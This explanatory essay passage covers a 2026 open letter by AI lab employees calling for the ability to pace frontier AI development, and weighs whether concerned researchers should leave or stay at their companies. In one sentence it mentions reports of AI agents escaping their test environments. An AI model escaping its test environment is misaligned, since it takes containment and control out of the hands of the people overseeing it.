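On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was for the US government to support an international effort to develop "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The Decoder notes that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary and did not call for a pause.

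A copy of the list made that day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By the next day the total had passed 1,200, according to Fortune (2026).

The number of signatories is good evidence of concern inside the companies, but weak evidence of how many people want to leave. The letter was about government policy, and supporting it did not commit anyone to changing jobs. Recruiters and sales staff also signed, so the total is not a count of capabilities researchers. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, perhaps because some expected being named to hurt them at work.

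People with very different views signed. Jeremy Hadfield, of Anthropic, wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of any future without a negotiated slowdown soon. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a statement by Drake Thomas, who was still working at Anthropic, estimating a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction.

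Nicholas Joseph signed as the head of pretraining at Anthropic, writing that a "rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous for society." Irpan, who had moved to safety two years earlier, also signed, as did Coxon, who quit six weeks later. They shared a concern about speed but evidently made different decisions about their own careers.

### The case for leaving

The simplest argument for leaving is that people should stop doing work they consider harmful. How much their departure slows AI development depends on whether the company replaces them, as the earlier example of a capabilities engineer showed. A leading specialist is harder to replace than a recent hire, but also gives up more influence by leaving.

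Irving makes a stronger argument, quoted by Mowshowitz, that AI has become dangerous enough that stopping alone is rational. One person or company that stops also makes it easier for others to follow. The letter's signatories thought competition kept any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes a comparison that Irving thinks is wrong, likening the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they stopped.

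The disagreement is partly about numbers. For someone who cares about the harm to everyone, stopping alone is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of disaster × harm from disaster > cost of stopping

A single researcher who stops can reduce the chance of a disaster only slightly, but the loss from one person stopping is also small compared with a disaster. The benefit of stopping grows if others follow and shrinks if a less careful competitor takes the lead. Irving accepts that whether to stop depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz did not yet agree that everyone should stop, but had become much less sure after learning more about the summer's security incidents.

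Some evidence suggests that a departure can influence people outside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Within days, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to a coordinated slowdown. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links this to Coxon's post, other resignations and reports of AI agents escaping their test environments. The resignation was probably not the main cause, since OpenAI had already paused some training in August, and few people who quit will get as much attention as Coxon did.

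Another reason to leave is that a job can distort a person's judgment. Someone may join a company to gain experience or influence, then keep finding reasons to stay as their shares vest. Bengio's account partly supports this, because he dismissed the risks for years while his work and self-image depended on AI being beneficial. But he was a professor at the time, and people in the safety field can become attached to their views too.

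### The case for staying

Many people worry that if the most concerned researchers leave, the least concerned will be in charge. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 capabilities researchers are seriously worried and half of those 30 leave. If the company doesn't replace them, the share who are worried falls from 30% to about 18% (15 of 85). Transferring those 15 to safety work within the company would lower the capabilities team's share just as much, although they could still argue informally with their former colleagues.

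Growth can also reduce the share of a team that is worried, even if no one leaves. If the company instead triples its team to 300 and only 10% of the newcomers are worried, the worried share falls to 17%. This may be the bigger problem at Anthropic, which has grown to more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

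The fear is most convincing when worried people are rare and hold important positions. The July letter suggests that they aren't rare, since Anthropic's 533 signatures equal roughly a tenth of its later headcount and other worried employees may have had reasons not to sign. But losing Joseph could matter far more than losing a new engineer, because the head of pretraining can argue directly with the people who decide when to start a training run.

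Staying therefore makes more sense for someone who can name a decision they have influenced or expect to influence soon. A junior researcher who hopes to change the company's culture may have to wait years for enough authority to do so. Nobody has shown to what extent pressure from worried capabilities staff contributed to the 2026 delays at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Insiders can also warn the public about things outsiders can't see, which is valuable but requires access to the right information and a willingness to risk their jobs. The company may keep them away from sensitive work after a warning, so they may get only one chance. Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He warned about where competition was leading, which he did not need years of access to describe.

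The last argument is about money. In the pay example, a researcher who stays at the company earns $1 million a year and could donate $250,000, enough to pay one person's salary at the nonprofit. Ignoring taxes, donating would cost the researcher a quarter of their pay, while taking the nonprofit job would cost three-quarters. In theory, either choice adds one person to safety work.

Hiring managers report a shortage of experienced people, so in practice the nonprofit may not find anyone as good as a donor who has spent ten years training large models. The donor would also still be contributing to capabilities, and would have to keep giving as their expenses grew and their next shares were about to vest.
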